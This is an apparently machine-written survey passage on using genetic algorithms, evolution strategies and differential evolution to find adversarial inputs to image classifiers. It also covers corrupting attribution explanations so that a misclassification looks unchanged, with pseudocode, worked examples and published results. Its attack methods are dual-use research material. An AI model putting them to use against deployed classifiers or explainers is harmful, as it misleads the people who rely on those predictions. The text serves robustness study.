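# Genetic algorithms for finding adversarial inputs to neural networks and explanation methods without gradients

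## Adversarial inputs, explanation methods and what an outside searcher can see

An adversarial input is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model makes an error on it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the change is too small for a viewer to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an extreme case in which changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made the image network Inception v3 misclassify photographs. A small change can also leave the label the same but distort the explanation, which is the map or list of numbers that a separate tool computes to show which parts of the input drove the prediction.

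Most methods for finding adversarial inputs follow the gradient, which measures how fast a model's output changes with each input value. A genetic algorithm doesn't need the gradient. It keeps a population of slightly altered inputs, scores each one by running the model on it, and breeds new candidates from the better ones until one succeeds or the search reaches its limit. It therefore works on systems whose owners keep the internals secret, and on those with no usable gradient, such as some of the most common explanation methods.

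### The search problem

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns K scores, one for each class. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072 and K is 10. In most networks, a final step called softmax turns the raw outputs (the logits) into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

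The searcher adds a change δ to the original input x to get x' = x + δ. The size of δ is limited to a distance r, and the set of all inputs within r of x is the norm ball B(x, r). Carlini and Wagner describe the three distances in common use. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it allows every pixel to change, but only slightly. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.03 lets each value move by seven or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by the full 0.03 gives an L2 distance of 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7, so a radius means little without knowing which distance it refers to. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception exactly. For example, shifting a photograph sideways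 by one pixel is nearly invisible but can be a large change by all three.

An untargeted search succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted search must produce a particular one. Targeted searches are harder, and how much harder depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random target class, the easiest class and the hardest class. They also warn that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an untargeted search succeeds on a fifth of the inputs without changing them. Evaluations usually avoid this by starting from inputs that the model classifies correctly.

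Each of these goals amounts to finding the x' in B(x, r) that maximises or minimises some number F(x'), subject to a condition on x'. For misclassification, a natural choice of F is the margin J, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one, and the model errs once J reaches zero. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a study of how stable explanations are under small changes, instead uses J as the condition and takes F to be the explanation discrepancy D, which measures how far the explanation g(x') lies from g(x). One task is to maximise D while J stays below zero, which yields a correct prediction with a badly altered explanation. The other is to minimise D while J is at or above zero, which yields a wrong prediction whose explanation looks just like the original.

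### What a query returns

How to solve such a problem depends on what the searcher can observe. In the white-box setting, the searcher can use the model's weights and gradients. One backward pass through the network gives the slope for all 3,072 input values, and Carlini and Wagner assumed this access throughout. This assumes a lot about an intruder's access, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says the main reason for assuming it is that testers want to know how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. In the black-box setting, the searcher can only send inputs and read outputs. Each evaluation of the target on one input is called a query. NIST places a range of grey-box settings between these two, in which the searcher knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights.

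Black-box models differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 published attacks on image classifiers partly by what a query returns: the scores of all classes, the scores of only the top few, or only the winning label. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the genetic algorithm to these attacks, assumes the most informative case, in which the attacker sees every class's score but not the logits.

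An attacker who sees less of a network's output can need far more queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports targeted attacks on an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The method, which estimates the gradient from queries, needed a median of 11,550 queries when it could read all the scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The success rate fell much less, from 99.2% to 93.6% and then 90%. The paper cites a commercial image-checking service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions, so a million queries would cost at least $2,400.

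*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that label-only access is the realistic setting because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Suya and colleagues consider access to the top few scores the most typical, but found only one earlier attack designed for it. Their own attack outperformed that one but mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only labels. Since a searcher can always ignore the scores, the difference must come from the attack methods. Query counts therefore depend on the method as well as the access, and the steep rise that Ilyas and colleagues recorded is partly due to their own method.

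### Explanations as a fourth kind of output

Neither of these classifications covers explanations. NIST defines query access as receiving predictions, "labels or model confidences", and Suya and colleagues' list ends with the full set of scores. Some systems, however, return an explanation with the prediction, and the search then targets the model and explainer together. The explanation gives the searcher more to measure, often one number per input value, whereas the classifier returns ten numbers in all. The searcher can also try to corrupt the explanation itself, which matters wherever a person relies on it to decide whether to trust the prediction. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) mentions medical diagnosis as an example.

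The explanations in question are mostly attribution maps, which give each input feature a number for its influence on the prediction. Gradient-based explainers compute the map by passing signals back through the network:

- Gradient×Input multiplies each input value by the slope of the class score with respect to that value.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline such as a black image, averages the slopes along the straight line from there to x, and multiplies each average by the distance that the value has travelled.
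- Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse feature maps. It weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to it and adds them up, which gives a blurred picture of the regions that count.

Perturbation-based explainers also treat the model as a black box. LIME samples many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, fits a simple model such as a linear regression to the results, and reports its coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds features to a baseline one at a time, in various orders, and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. Both methods run the model many times for a single explanation, so querying a classifier with LIME attached takes far more computation than querying the classifier alone.

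The methods nearly agree when the score is a linear function of the input. If feature i has weight wᵢ, then Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP (the last two with a baseline of zeros) all assign it wᵢxᵢ, while LIME's regression recovers wᵢ itself. The methods give different results on nonlinear functions, including real neural networks.

An explanation can also give a black-box searcher gradient information that normally requires white-box access. A searcher who receives a raw Gradient×Input map and knows the input x can divide the map by x element by element to recover the gradient wherever x isn't zero. A LIME map provides only a smoothed estimate of the slope.

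Some explainers limit how well a searcher can hide a misclassification. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the numbers in the map for a class add up to that class's score minus the baseline's score, which is close to zero for a suitable baseline. Suppose the label moves from y to y'. If the score for y falls by some amount, the entries in the map for y must change by at least that amount in total, and the same holds for y' when its score rises. After the change y' must score at least as high as y, so the two shifts together must be at least as large as the model's original lead for y over y'. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the average change across the two maps is at least half that lead, whatever the size of δ. The bound applies only to the two maps together. Earlier attacks considered the map for a single class, and Boopathy and colleagues showed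 that such an attack can keep that map steady while the other visibly changes. A claim that an explanation "did not change" should therefore state which class it explains.

### Why guessing fails

The simplest black-box search is simple Monte Carlo, which draws independent random inputs from the norm ball, queries the network on each, and keeps the best. A linear example, based on an argument by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, illustrates how poorly this works, though it is not a model of any real network.

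Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the weights have mixed signs but the same size m, and each value can change by at most ε. The worst change moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by 3,072 × εm. If a coin toss sets the direction for each value instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × εm. The worst change is therefore √3,072, or about 55, standard deviations above the mean for random changes.

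Huang and colleagues gave simple Monte Carlo 500,000 samples when they compared it with a genetic algorithm. In the linear example, the best of 500,000 coin-toss changes reaches about 4.7 standard deviations, or 9% of the maximum. Noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε reaches only about 5%, because most values then change by less than ε. Ten million times as many coin-toss draws would raise the best result only to about 7.3 standard deviations, and the chance that a single draw reaches even half the maximum is below one in 10¹⁶⁶.

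The square root holds beyond this example. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √d times as large as the worst-case change to flip the label. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to classifiers whose boundaries between classes curve only gently, and found that deep image networks followed the prediction closely. They also studied a case between random noise and the worst-case change, with a more encouraging result for a searcher. If the search is limited to a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions, the worst-case change within it needs to be only about ten times as long as the worst-case change overall.

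Real networks depart from the linear picture, so the 9% should not be applied to any actual classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and their fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value by ε according to the sign of its slope, rests on that idea. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and rejected it, finding that the original and adversarial inputs lay in different linear regions of the network and that the output bent more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

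An experiment that doesn't rely on linearity supports the broader point that random points in the ball seldom resemble the harmful ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial inputs, while a network of the same kind trained on adversarial inputs misclassified 17.9%. A network trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2%.

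Guessing makes no use of the scores it gets back. In the linear example, a searcher can instead start from one random pattern of signs, flip them one at a time and keep each flip that raises the score. This reaches the exact maximum after 3,073 queries, without a gradient. The method is not guaranteed to find the maximum for a real network, because the best change to one pixel depends on the changes to the others.

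## The genetic algorithm, step by step, from Holland to constrained search

A search that flips signs one at a time follows a single candidate and can get stuck when pixels interact. A genetic algorithm makes most of its new candidates by combining parts of several earlier ones that scored well.

### Holland's bit strings

John Holland developed the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and published its theory in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Holland, 1975, reissued in 1992). In the popular article *Genetic Algorithms*, he later recalled that the first attempts to bring evolution into computing fared poorly because they relied on mutation to produce new combinations of genes. He had become convinced that mating, which recombines whole groups of genes, was a critical part of evolution. He gave mutation only a supporting role, flipping about one symbol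 in 10,000 to guard against the population becoming too uniform to evolve further.

Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, distinguishes two meanings of "genetic algorithm". Strictly, the term refers to Holland's own model, which Whitley calls the canonical genetic algorithm. In this model, candidates are strings of zeros and ones that reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and a few bits flip at random. More broadly, the term covers any method that keeps a population and uses selection and recombination.

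The attacks on neural networks are genetic algorithms in the looser sense. Bit strings work poorly for photographs because flipping the leading bit of an 8-bit colour value changes it by 128 steps, while an L∞ limit of 0.03 allows a change of only seven. Alzantot and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both evolve the pixel values directly, so they can keep each mutation small.

### The loop

GenAttack, the attack by Alzantot and colleagues, works in essentially the following way for an L∞ limit r around the original input x:

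```
input: original x, radius r, population size N, temperature τ,
       mutation probability ρ, mutation range α, generation limit G

P ← N copies of x, with noise from [−r, r] added to every feature
for g = 1 to G:
    query the target on each member of P and compute its fitness
    best ← the member of P with the highest fitness
    if best meets the goal: return best
    Q ← {best}                                          # elitism
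    w ← softmax(fitness / τ)
    while Q has fewer than N members:
        draw parents a and b from P with probabilities w  # selection
        child ← for each feature, the value in a or in b  # crossover
        for each feature of child, with probability ρ:
            add noise from [−αr, αr]                      # mutation
        move any feature further than r from x back to r  # projection
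        add child to Q
    P ← Q
return best, marked as a failure
```

The fitness has to rise as a candidate improves. Alzantot and colleagues want the model to output a chosen class t, so they define fitness as the logarithm of the score for t minus the logarithm of the summed scores of all the other classes. A candidate's fitness therefore increases when the score for t rises or the sum of the other scores falls.

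Huang and colleagues start from either uniform or Gaussian noise and stress that the starting candidates should be diverse. Diversity matters because crossover can only rearrange values already in the population.

A search for a wrong label can stop as soon as it finds one, but finding a large explanation discrepancy doesn't show that it is the largest. Huang and colleagues therefore run the search for the largest discrepancy until the budget is used up or successive generations stop producing better results.

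### Choosing the parents

A small example shows what each operator does. An input has four features, each change δᵢ is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the hidden score is 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 3δ₃ + δ₄. The best pattern is (+,−,+,+), with a score of 0.7. The searcher doesn't know this and starts with four candidates:

| Candidate | Signs of δ₁ to δ₄ | Fitness | Chance per draw (softmax, τ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
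| A | + + − + | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | + − − − | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| C | − − + + | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| D | − + + − | −0.1 | 0.10 |

The canonical algorithm uses roulette selection, which picks candidate i with probability Fᵢ / ΣFⱼ, where F is fitness. The four fitness values here add up to zero, so the formula divides by zero.

Roulette selection needs positive fitness values, but adversarial searches often produce negative ones. If every value is negative, the signs cancel when each value is divided by the total, and the order reverses. For example, if two candidates have fitness −0.9 and −0.1, the worse one is selected with probability 0.9. With mixed signs, some of the computed probabilities are negative or greater than one.

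The published formulas of both attacks have this problem. Alzantot and colleagues choose parents by softmax, which works with negative fitness, but they then take each feature from the first parent with probability F₁ / (F₁ + F₂). Their fitness is negative whenever the target class scores below one half, as it does for most of a search, and the formula then takes more features from the worse parent. Huang and colleagues give the roulette formula but deliberately make fitness negative for some candidates. The programs may well rescale the values first, so these errors may not have affected the results, but anyone who rebuilds the attacks from the papers has to add that step.

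Adding a constant to every fitness makes the wheel usable, but the size of the constant determines how strongly selection favours the best candidate. Adding 0.2 to the four values gives C 62.5% of the spins, while adding 1 gives it 32.5%.

Softmax selection avoids the problem by giving candidate i the probability exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Fⱼ/τ), which is always positive and doesn't change when all the fitness values shift by the same amount. The temperature τ sets the selection pressure. At τ = 0.2, C is drawn 71% of the time. At 0.05 it is drawn 99.9% of the time, so the population would soon consist of near-copies of C. At 2 it is drawn 29% of the time, barely more often than if the choice were random. A suitable temperature depends on the scale of the fitness, so a value that works for log-probabilities may be useless for explanation discrepancies.

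Tournament selection uses only the rank order of the candidates. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, describes the usual form, which picks two candidates at random and makes the better one a parent. If every candidate takes part in exactly two tournaments, the best one always gets two of the N places. In this example, C would fill half the places whether its lead was 0.4 or 0.0004.

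### Combining and altering them

One-point crossover, the standard choice for bit strings, cuts both parents at the same random place and swaps the tails. In uniform crossover, a separate coin toss determines which parent each feature comes from. Huang and colleagues use a similar method that exchanges a random half of the features, and GenAttack uses uniform crossover with a weighted coin.

Suppose the search draws B (+,−,−,−) and C (−,−,+,+) as parents. Uniform crossover produces the optimum (+,−,+,+) if the child takes δ₁ from B and both δ₃ and δ₄ from C. The parents agree on δ₂, so the probability is 1/8. If the search also keeps the mirror-image child, which takes each feature from the other parent, the probability that one of the two is the optimum rises to 1/4. One-point crossover does better here, because two of the three possible cuts, after the first or second feature, produce the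 optimum.

One-point crossover has this advantage only because δ₃ and δ₄ are neighbours. In an image, the order of the features depends largely on the file format. If a program stores a 32 × 32 colour channel row by row, horizontal neighbours are one place apart and vertical neighbours are 32 places apart, so a random cut is 32 times as likely to separate the vertical pair. Uniform crossover separates any two features with probability 1/2, wherever they are.

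Mutation supplies values that the population never had or has lost. Whitley gives a typical rate of less than 1% per bit. At Holland's rate of one in 10,000, nearly three-quarters of the children of an image with 3,072 features would have no mutations.

Projection then returns the child to the norm ball. For an L∞ limit, any feature that has moved by more than r is set back to a distance of exactly r. Only mutation can cause this, since crossover takes each value from a parent that was already inside the limit. With an L2 limit, crossover can also put the child outside the ball. If one parent changes only the first feature, by r, and the other changes only the second, by r, a child that inherits both changes lies at a distance of 1.41r. The L2 projection shrinks the whole change by a common factor until its length is r. Crossover can also exceed a pixel limit (L0), because two parents that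 alter different pixels can have a child that alters up to twice as many. Under all these limits, the search must also keep every value within the range of a valid image.

One generation might then run as follows, with mutation flipping each sign with probability 0.1. Elitism copies C unchanged, and three children fill the other places. Parents C and C produce another C, but mutation flips its fourth sign, so it scores 0.1. B and C produce the optimum, which mutation doesn't change. C and D produce (−,+,+,+), which scores 0.1. The new population scores 0.3, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, so the mean rises from zero to 0.3. This run was fairly lucky, since the chance that at least one of three children is the optimum is about 20%.

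### When crossover helps

Holland based his case for crossover on what he called building blocks. Every string belongs to many regions of the search space at once, such as "all patterns with a plus in third place", and its score is evidence about all of them. Whitley counts 2^L − 1 such regions for a string of length L, or 15 for each of the four candidates here. Holland argued that a population of a few thousand strings therefore samples far more regions than that, and he considered this the method's main advantage over others.

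His schema theorem makes part of the argument precise. Let n members of the population lie in a region, with mean fitness f_S, and let f be the mean of the whole population. If crossover and mutation throw a member out of the region with probabilities of at most c and m, the expected number in the next generation is at least

n × (f_S / f) × (1 − c) × (1 − m).

The formula needs positive fitness, so we add 0.2 to each value in the example. The population mean is then 0.2, and the two members with a plus in third place, C and D, average 0.3. Before any losses, selection is expected to raise their number from two to three. A plus is the correct sign for δ₃, and by the same calculation selection also favours the correct signs for δ₂ and δ₄.

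For δ₁, selection favours the wrong sign. The correct plus occurs only in A and B, which average 0.1, so its expected count falls from two to one. This happens because every candidate in this population with a plus in first place has a minus in third place, and the large weight on δ₃ hides the effect of δ₁. Selection alone would keep copying C with its wrong sign for δ₁. Crossing C with A or B breaks the accidental link between the first and third signs.

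The benefit of combining two parents depends on the mutation rate. With softmax selection at temperature 0.2 and a mutation rate of 0.1 per sign, a child of two parents has a 7.2% chance of being the optimum, compared with 5.3% for a mutated copy of a single parent. At a mutation rate of 0.25, the chances are 8.8% and 8.3%, so most of the advantage is gone.

### When crossover hurts

Now let the score be δ₁ × δ₂. The two best patterns are (+,+) and (−,−), which each score 0.01. If they are crossed uniformly, a child is equally likely to have one of these patterns or one of the two worst, (+,−) and (−,+), which score −0.01. One-point crossover can cut only between the two features, so it always produces the two worst patterns. Whether a sign helps depends on the sign of the other feature, so a child gains nothing from inheriting one feature's sign alone.

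Whitley uses the biologists' word epistasis for such interactions between variables. Holland knew of the problem and argued that crossover could still work if the interacting genes sit close together. In a string of six genes, one-point crossover can break up a block of the first two only if the cut falls between them, which is one chance in five. Every cut can break up a block of the first and last genes. Uniform crossover doesn't protect nearby genes in this way, because a child inherits a particular group of k genes from a given parent with probability 1/2ᵏ, however close together they are.

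For adversarial inputs, the value of crossover depends on how strongly pixels interact inside the norm ball. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right that networks behave almost linearly, crossover would be fairly safe but hard to justify, because flipping signs one at a time solves the four-feature example in five queries, only one more than the genetic algorithm needs to score its starting population. The later evidence against near-linearity suggests that crossover is less safe. The theoretical case for crossover is strongest between these extremes, where features interact within small groups and the groups contribute more or less independently. Testing whether real networks are like that requires experiments that compare genetic algorithms with simpler searches.

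### Searching under a constraint

Some searches maximize a quantity under a constraint. For example, they may increase the explanation discrepancy D while keeping the margin J below zero. A candidate that meets the constraint is called feasible.

The traditional method subtracts from the fitness a penalty equal to the size of the violation times a constant R that the user picks. Deb tested this on welded-beam design, a standard engineering problem, with 50 runs for each value of R. At R = 1, 13 runs found no feasible design in 40,080 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With larger values, every run found feasible designs, but most ended more than 50% away from the optimum. Deb attributes this to the first feasible candidate's large advantage, which makes the population converge on it too early.

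The alternative is to rank every feasible candidate above every infeasible one. Huang and colleagues cite Powell and Skolnick's *Using Genetic Algorithms in Engineering Design Optimization with Non-Linear Constraints* (1993) for this idea. In Deb's tournament, a feasible candidate beats an infeasible one, the better objective wins between two feasible candidates, and the smaller violation wins between two infeasible ones. No comparison mixes the objective with the violation, so there is no penalty constant R to choose. According to Deb, earlier methods with similar rules still needed penalty constants. His method can lose diversity once it has found feasible candidates, so he adds a niching step to keep them spread out.

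Feasibility ranking can also save queries when the target is an explanation. Deb remarks that a designer wouldn't bother to work out the cost of a design that can't be built. Similarly, the algorithm can check a candidate's label with one query and compute the explanation only if the label is still right, which saves many queries with LIME or SHAP.

Huang and colleagues use a simpler version. Their fitness is D for a feasible candidate and −D for an infeasible one, which puts all the feasible candidates first. Among the infeasible ones, however, it gives a different order from Deb's rules, as four invented candidates show:

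| Candidate | Margin J | Discrepancy D | Place under Deb's rules | Signed fitness | Place by signed fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 2.0 | 1st | 2.0 | 1st |
| 2 | −0.40 | 1.2 | 2nd | 1.2 | 2nd |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 3rd | −5.0 | 4th |
| 4 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 4th | −3.0 | 3rd |

Candidate 3 is only just misclassified and has by far the largest discrepancy, yet the signed fitness ranks it last. This probably does little harm, because most points near a correctly classified input keep their label and the search has plenty of feasible candidates.

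The opposite task, a wrong prediction with an unchanged explanation, starts with almost no feasible candidates. Huang and colleagues therefore begin with J itself as the fitness, which moves the population towards misclassification. Once the model misclassifies more than half of the population, they switch to a fitness that rewards a small D and is negative for any candidate the model still classifies correctly.

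### What the convergence theorems prove

The schema theorem does not guarantee that the search ends at the best solution. In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994), Rudolph pointed out that even if all n members of a population are already optimal, the theorem's lower bound for the next generation is less than n. He then answered the question for bit strings using a different method.

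Rudolph treated the whole population as one state of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. Mutation has a positive probability of flipping any set of bits, and selection can leave the result unchanged, so the canonical algorithm can go from any population to any other in a single generation. Such a chain settles into a long-run distribution in which every population has a positive probability, including those that don't contain the optimum. Rudolph counts an algorithm as convergent only if the probability that its population contains the optimum tends to one, so the canonical algorithm never converges, whatever the starting population, crossover operator or objective. It reaches the optimum in finite expected time, but keeps losing it and finding it again.

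Softmax selection at a fixed temperature has the same defect, since it also gives every member a positive chance of being selected, which is all the proof requires. Rescaling the fitness doesn't help either, at least for the population as a whole. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* proves that no scaling method in a large class makes the population converge to one with only optimal members.

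Rudolph added a slot that holds the best string found so far and takes no part in breeding. The algorithm has some chance of reaching the optimum from any other state, and once the optimum is in the slot, nothing can replace it. The probability that the slot holds the optimum therefore tends to one as the number of generations grows.

GenAttack differs slightly from this model because its best member also breeds. Rudolph's two convergence theorems don't cover that case, though he cites earlier proofs that do. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which elitist algorithms converge on spaces of any kind. His *Convergence of Non-Elitist Strategies* gives sufficient conditions for convergence without elitism.

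None of this helps a searcher with a finite budget. Rudolph considered the limit result of no practical interest, because a searcher with unlimited time could try every string. Simple Monte Carlo has the same guarantee if the searcher keeps the best draw, but it is hopeless in 3,072 dimensions.

The theorem requires only that mutation have a positive probability of turning any string into any other, and that probability can be extremely small. Mutation at rate ρ turns one string of length l into another with probability ρ^H × (1 − ρ)^(l − H), where H is the number of places in which they differ. For a random pattern of 3,072 signs, half of them wrong, the probability of correcting exactly those signs in one step is highest at ρ = 1/2, where it is about one in 10⁹²⁵. In practice, successful searches make many small improvements, and the theorem has no bearing on how often these occur.

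The useful quantity is the time to the first success. Rudolph (1997), in the handbook chapter *Genetic algorithms*, shows how to use measures of local progress to bound the expected time until an elitist algorithm first finds the optimum or any member of a chosen set. The set could be all the misclassified inputs in a norm ball. Applying the bound requires knowing how likely a generation is to make progress at each stage, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network.

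### Evolution strategies and differential evolution

Two other families of methods improve a set of candidates using only their scores, and papers on attacks often group them with genetic algorithms.

An evolution strategy samples around a current point and uses the scores to decide where to sample next. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) traces the family to the (1+1) strategy, a plain random search that randomly perturbs one candidate and keeps the new version if it is better. CMA-ES, a later member, also adapts the shape of its sampling distribution.

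The natural evolution strategy, which attackers have used most, draws N random vectors ξₙ from a normal distribution and moves the centre μ of the cloud in the direction

(1/N) × Σ F(μ + σξₙ) ξₙ,

where σ is the width of the cloud. Each random vector counts in proportion to the score that it produced. For the linear score in the example, the average of this expression is exactly σ × (2, −1, 3, 1), which is the gradient times σ. Roith and colleagues show that for smooth functions and small σ the expectation is still approximately a multiple of the gradient. A natural evolution strategy is therefore a way of estimating the gradient from queries, whereas a genetic algorithm never computes a direction at all.

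Differential evolution uses the differences between candidates to generate new ones. For each member of the population, it picks three others, a, b and c, computes a + s(b − c) with a scale factor s, and mixes the features of the result with those of the member. The new candidate replaces the member only if it scores at least as well, so the method needs no separate elitism.

With a = A, b = C, c = B and s = 0.5, the four-feature example gives (0, 0.1, 0, 0.2), or (0, 0.1, 0, 0.1) after projection. This candidate scores zero and would replace D, which scored −0.1. Two of its changes are zero, a value that none of the four candidates had, so crossover could not have produced it. The steps also shrink as the candidates move closer together, so the search becomes finer without a schedule for the mutation range.

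## Image classifiers, from evolved fooling images to GenAttack (2015–2019)

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015, is one of the best-known early uses of evolution against image networks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from random images and evolved pictures that meant nothing to a viewer but that a network labelled with near certainty. These "fooling images" aren't adversarial inputs in the strict sense, because they have no original and no norm ball to stay inside. The search for them works in much the same way as a search for adversarial inputs, though, and in both cases the designer has to choose which numbers evolution should vary.

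### Pictures evolved from noise

Nguyen and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small network that reads the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A picture's fitness was the score the network gave it for a class.

Nguyen and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites because a separate run for each of 1,000 classes would have taken a lot of computation. The algorithm keeps an archive of the best picture found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these pictures at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. The network returns scores for all the classes at once, and the new picture replaces the stored one in every class where it scores higher. A picture that evolved towards one breed of dog can therefore replace the stored picture for another breed. They report that evolving towards one class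 at a time gave the same results with more computation, but they don't show the data.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (2015) tested two encodings, or ways of writing a picture as a list of genes. The direct encoding lists the pixel values themselves, 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels. The indirect encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function makes the picture symmetrical from left to right, and a sine function makes a pattern repeat. Evolution changes the CPPN's weights, functions and connections, so a single mutation can change the whole picture.

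| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median score for the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The choice of encoding made no difference to the score on the digits, but it did on ImageNet. The direct encoding reached a score of 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the CPPNs did far better with a quarter as many generations.

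The mutation schedule may explain part of that gap. The direct search starts by changing a tenth of the numbers in each child and halves that rate every 1,000 generations. If the search followed this schedule exactly, the average child would have less than one changed number after generation 15,000, and about 96% of the children in the last 1,000 generations would be exact copies of their parents. The search would therefore have almost stopped well before the run ended.

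Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. Some of the CPPN pictures contain a feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, but few viewers would guess the class without being told. The researchers' explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be much larger than the part real photographs occupy, and a picture deep inside that region gets a high score even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

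Gradient ascent on AlexNet also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures with scores of 99.99%, so the weakness doesn't depend on evolution. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three different networks, evolution still found pictures that scored at least 90% for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. Fifteen rounds of this did not protect LeNet, but for AlexNet a single round cut the median score from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect the results differed because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

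### One pixel and five numbers

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, went back to real photographs. Their attack can change a single pixel to any colour, so each candidate is just five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values.

The search uses differential evolution with 400 candidates, a scale factor of 0.5, no crossover and at most 100 generations. The printed formula adds two candidates where differential evolution subtracts one from the other. The plus sign is probably a misprint, because Su and colleagues call the formula the usual one, and with coordinates spread evenly between 1 and 32, adding would give new coordinates that average 33, outside the image.

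They attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The test images came from the original CIFAR-10 test set and from a Kaggle competition set that includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures. The table gives the share of images for which the attack made the network give any wrong label.

| Network | One-pixel attack, Kaggle images | Random pixels, Kaggle images | One-pixel attack, original images |
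|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The paper's abstract leads with 68.36%, the average of the first column. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports 70.97%, probably from an earlier version of the paper. The last column is a better guide to ordinary photographs because Su and colleagues used only clean images that the networks classified correctly, whereas the Kaggle test included images that the networks already misclassified. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), kept the search settings and also counted only correctly classified images.

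Targeted attacks, which must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, were much harder and succeeded in only 3.6% to 6.0% of cases on the original images. On ImageNet, whose images have about 50 times as many pixels, the untargeted attack used the same number of queries and changed AlexNet's label for 16% of the images.

The random baseline in the middle column gave a random colour to a random pixel. Su and colleagues report its budget inconsistently, as both 100 tries per image and the same 80,000 evaluations that differential evolution received. If it had only 100 tries, it did remarkably well on two of the three networks. Even with 80,000, it did far better than random noise can be expected to do in a 3,072-dimensional norm ball, because a pixel's position and colour take only five numbers to describe, and a space that small can be explored by chance.

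One-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image can be searched systematically if only extreme colours are tried. The image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, and setting each colour channel to its minimum or maximum gives eight colours, so a full scan takes 8,192 queries. The one-pixel attack needed between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on average for the CIFAR-10 networks. The scan would miss images whose classification only a moderate colour can change. But the attack's average successful change was between 123 and 145 of the 255 brightness steps in each channel, so large changes are a sensible place to start. Comparing the attack with this scan would show more clearly what differential evolution adds.

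A pixel that changes by half the brightness range is often visible, so the attack is small in only one of the three usual senses. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial inputs to many small changes that add up across the image. Su and colleagues argue that this accumulation may not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive, since one large change can be enough.

### GenAttack's fitness and crossover

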